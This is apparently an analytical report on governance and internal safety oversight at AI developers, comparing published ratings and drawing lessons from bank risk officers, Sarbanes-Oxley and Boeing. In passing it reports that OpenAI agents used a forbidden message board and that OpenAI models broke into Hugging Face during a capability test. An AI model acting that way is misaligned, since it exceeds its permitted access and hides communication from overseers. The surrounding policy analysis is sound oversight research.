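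Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can speak up in practice. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure enforceably puts safety ahead of profit. Readers can therefore learn little from a good governance grade about who can stop a release.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, examines management more closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For governance, the researchers looked for named risk owners, a board risk committee, an executive risk officer, internal and external audit, and a culture in which staff can raise concerns. One researcher scored these criteria and two others reviewed the scores.

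| Company | Future of Life Institute, governance grade (July 2026) | SaferAI, risk governance score (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | F | 16% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), DeepSeek, Mistral | F | Not scored |
| G42 | Not graded | 38% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 25% |
| Nvidia | Not graded | 23% |
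| Amazon | Not graded | 21% |
| Naver | Not graded | 18% |
| Magic | Not graded | 10% |
| Cohere | Not graded | 7% |

SaferAI's scores cover Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

Both organisations rank Anthropic first, but they disagree about xAI, which received a failing governance grade from the institute but a higher score from SaferAI than Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI gives companies credit for the commitments in their frameworks, whether or not they keep them. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the promised test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published a month later, omitted them.

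A company can also earn a very high score for a single sentence in its framework. Naver received 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI, because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or the risk management committee. It is not publicly known whether Naver's directors have ever refused anything.

The institute's experts considered conduct as well as policy. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite a reasonable whistleblowing policy, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba also did not match their policies. This is evidence that published rules are a poor guide to what happens to employees who complain.

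Both sets of raters have possible conflicts of interest. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which it ranked second for governance. Sneha Revanur, one of the institute's seven experts, founded Encode, whose staff later helped write the September 2026 compliance review of OpenAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether any one expert was unusually harsh.

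A more serious limitation is that both ratings depend mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute also used news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered, but it had to assume that official reports were truthful. Anthropic led every area in the previous edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but in July 2026 OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment because of a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing.

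The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then, some OpenAI staff had seen agents using a forbidden message board, but the experts could not have known this. About five weeks after the cutoff, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests for dangerous abilities. The experts ranked OpenAI's risk assessment highly, which shows how little a careful outsider can learn from documents about how a company runs its tests.

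The ratings are more useful for finding gaps in companies' commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched its rivals' best governance commitment on each point would score 75%. The median company scored 20%. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Developers could evidently promise much more than they do, although the scores don't measure how much safer that would make them.

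### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks are easier to study because many have decades of published accounts and share prices, and the 2008 financial crisis tested them all at once. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using six facts about each bank:

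- Whether it had a chief risk officer.
- Whether that person was an executive officer.
- Whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives.
- How the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.
- Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance.
- Whether that committee met more often than average.

Pay is a reasonable sign of an executive's influence inside a bank. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, but even in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five highest-paid executives. Banks therefore still differed in the officer's status after all of them had created the position.

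Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days. This fall averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had falls 5% to 13% smaller the following year, depending on the method. The larger estimate would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a modest benefit but a worthwhile one for a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

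The link between stronger risk management and lower risk could arise because cautious banks both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. The study still found the link when it compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanent difference in culture is an unlikely explanation. A change in a bank's appetite for risk could still affect both, although the study's further tests suggest that this does not explain the whole result. Its evidence on how risk officers helped was unclear. Banks with stronger risk management at first seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that link disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size.

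They found that the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. An AI developer may also fail to reform after a serious incident unless someone outside the company insists on it.

### Banks that had to create risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This was closer to an experiment, because researchers could compare banks that had to change with banks that did not.

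*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that either requirement changed how risky the banks were. The result is less firm for chief risk officers, because too few banks had between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets to compare those just above and just below the asset threshold for that requirement.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, found that risk did fall across the industry after the law passed. The law made many other changes, such as subjecting large banks to stress tests, and some of these may have reduced risk even though the committees did not. Banks may also have become more careful because they had just been through a crisis.

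In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found that banks did not become less risky when the law forced them to create a risk committee. Banks that had created one voluntarily were less risky, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. The researchers also interviewed 14 committee chairs and concluded that the committees actively questioned management, but the tasks that regulators gave them limited how much monitoring they could do.

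These results are fairly consistent. A committee seems to help when a company wants one and appoints people who understand the subject, though such companies may also be safer for other reasons. A reluctant company can comply with a requirement to have one without changing much. OpenAI's committee falls between these cases, because the company created it voluntarily and two attorneys general later made it hard to remove.

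### Signatures and named managers

The best-known evidence on personal certification comes from 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American executives certify their companies' accounts. Earlier that summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors hardly reacted when executives signed. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied 42 bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose, particularly at banks that were hard for outsiders to understand. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to understand, so Hirtle's result may be more relevant. However, both studies measured what investors believed, and investors can be wrong about whether a signature makes accounts more accurate.

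Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often used real business decisions to improve their results, such as cutting research spending before the end of a quarter. An AI executive who had to certify the tests on released models might similarly let more risk build up in models that only staff use.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced several reforms at once, including a new regulator for auditors, so it's hard to isolate the effect of requiring executives to certify financial reports. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that the improvement couldn't be firmly attributed to the act.

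Requiring executives to certify financial reports doesn't guarantee a conviction when the reports are false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive prosecuted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The fraud totaled about $2.7 billion, and all five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

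Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities since 2016. Regulators can punish a manager if something goes wrong in an area they are responsible for and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers were originally going to have to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped this requirement before it took effect.

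The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that individual behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence, because banks have reason to please their supervisor.

Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. By mid-2023, more than seven years after it began, they had publicly fined only two senior bankers. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, a former technology chief at TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 over a botched move to a new computer system. A few more penalties have followed.

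The small number of fines does not by itself show whether the regime deterred misconduct or was ineffective. Staley kept his job for three years after his fine, which suggests that managers could be held personally responsible without losing their positions. The written statements are probably a more useful model for AI than the fines.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing shows what can happen when safety concerns have no regular route to directors. According to the Delaware lawsuit, its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Anyone who asked inside the company could have found warning signs. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who checked designs on the regulator's behalf, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. The US House transportation committee published the survey in 2020.

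A board safety committee might well have asked for that survey, and might also have asked why software that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor. But it could have received a reassuring answer, as the regulator did.

Boeing's board created a safety committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash, but this was not enough to fix the company's manufacturing problems. In January 2024, more than four years later, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. A month later, experts convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture.

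The Boeing case is weak evidence either way, because it covers only one company, which might have done even worse without the committee. It is still a useful warning for OpenAI, where the people who ran the dangerous tests were also far removed from the directors.

### How far this carries over to AI

Banks have measurable losses, experienced supervisors and settled rules on matters such as capital. A bank's risk officer can tell the chief executive how much the bank might lose on a bad day. A developer's head of safety is in a weaker position when arguing over a launch date, because researchers still dispute what the safety test results mean.

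Stockholders' interests also differ between banks and AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management were also more profitable, so stockholders had a reason to want it, whereas much of the loss from an AI accident would fall on third parties. For both reasons, a bank's arrangements would probably achieve less at an AI developer than they did at the bank.

A good counterargument is that clear responsibility matters more where standards are immature. A supervisor can check a bank's capital against a rule, whoever approved it. No equivalent rule exists for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so safety depends more on one person's judgement, and that person is more likely to think hard if they are named as responsible for the decision. This argument seems right, and it supports naming an executive and keeping written reasons even before there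 are agreed tests. It gives less support to a detailed set of committees, whose members would have no agreed standard to apply.

### Can internal oversight withstand commercial pressure?

Many critics think that no internal arrangement can withstand competition for long, and that only outside regulation will work. Evidence from the past year supports their view. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

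Even a fully independent board controls only one developer, which leaves a collective action problem among developers. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February.

The best reply is that regulators can't control risk from outside either. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that supervisors and investors could not fully contain risk-taking at banks, partly because outsiders struggle to tell skill from profits that come from hidden dangers. AI is at least as opaque. Someone inside the company usually has to recognise a problem first, as with OpenAI's message board, and can act on it sooner than a government could.

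The critics are right that voluntary restraint is fragile when rivals don't share it, and a law that binds every developer is the most direct remedy. But such a law would still depend on people inside each company finding dangers and reporting them honestly. The institute's experts seem to agree, since they recommend an executive risk officer for Google DeepMind and want OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

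### Do prescribed structures breed box-ticking?

Other sceptics worry that if a law requires a committee, companies will create one, fill its agenda with required paperwork and carry on as before. The Dodd-Frank studies are the strongest evidence for this. Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, concluded that companies might do better to tailor some specialised oversight to their own problems than to have general legislation impose it.

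However, those studies tested only whether a bank had a committee or an officer, which is the easiest thing to require and to fake. The earlier research found that rank, pay and expertise were associated with lower risk. A law could require some of what gives an overseer real power, such as a protected budget, direct access to directors and a rule that the chief executive can't unilaterally dismiss the head of safety. A company could try to evade these requirements too, but that would be harder.

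Voluntary oversight is also likely to be weakest at the companies that most need to improve. The banks that voluntarily created good committees were already the safer ones, and the same is probably true of AI developers. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index had not published a safety framework.

Officials can also make box-ticking harder by asking for examples instead of organization charts. They could ask a head of safety to describe their last three objections to a release and what happened after each. If the head of safety has reviewed thirty models in two years without ever objecting, the company may be exceptionally careful, but a regulator should check the test results before concluding that.
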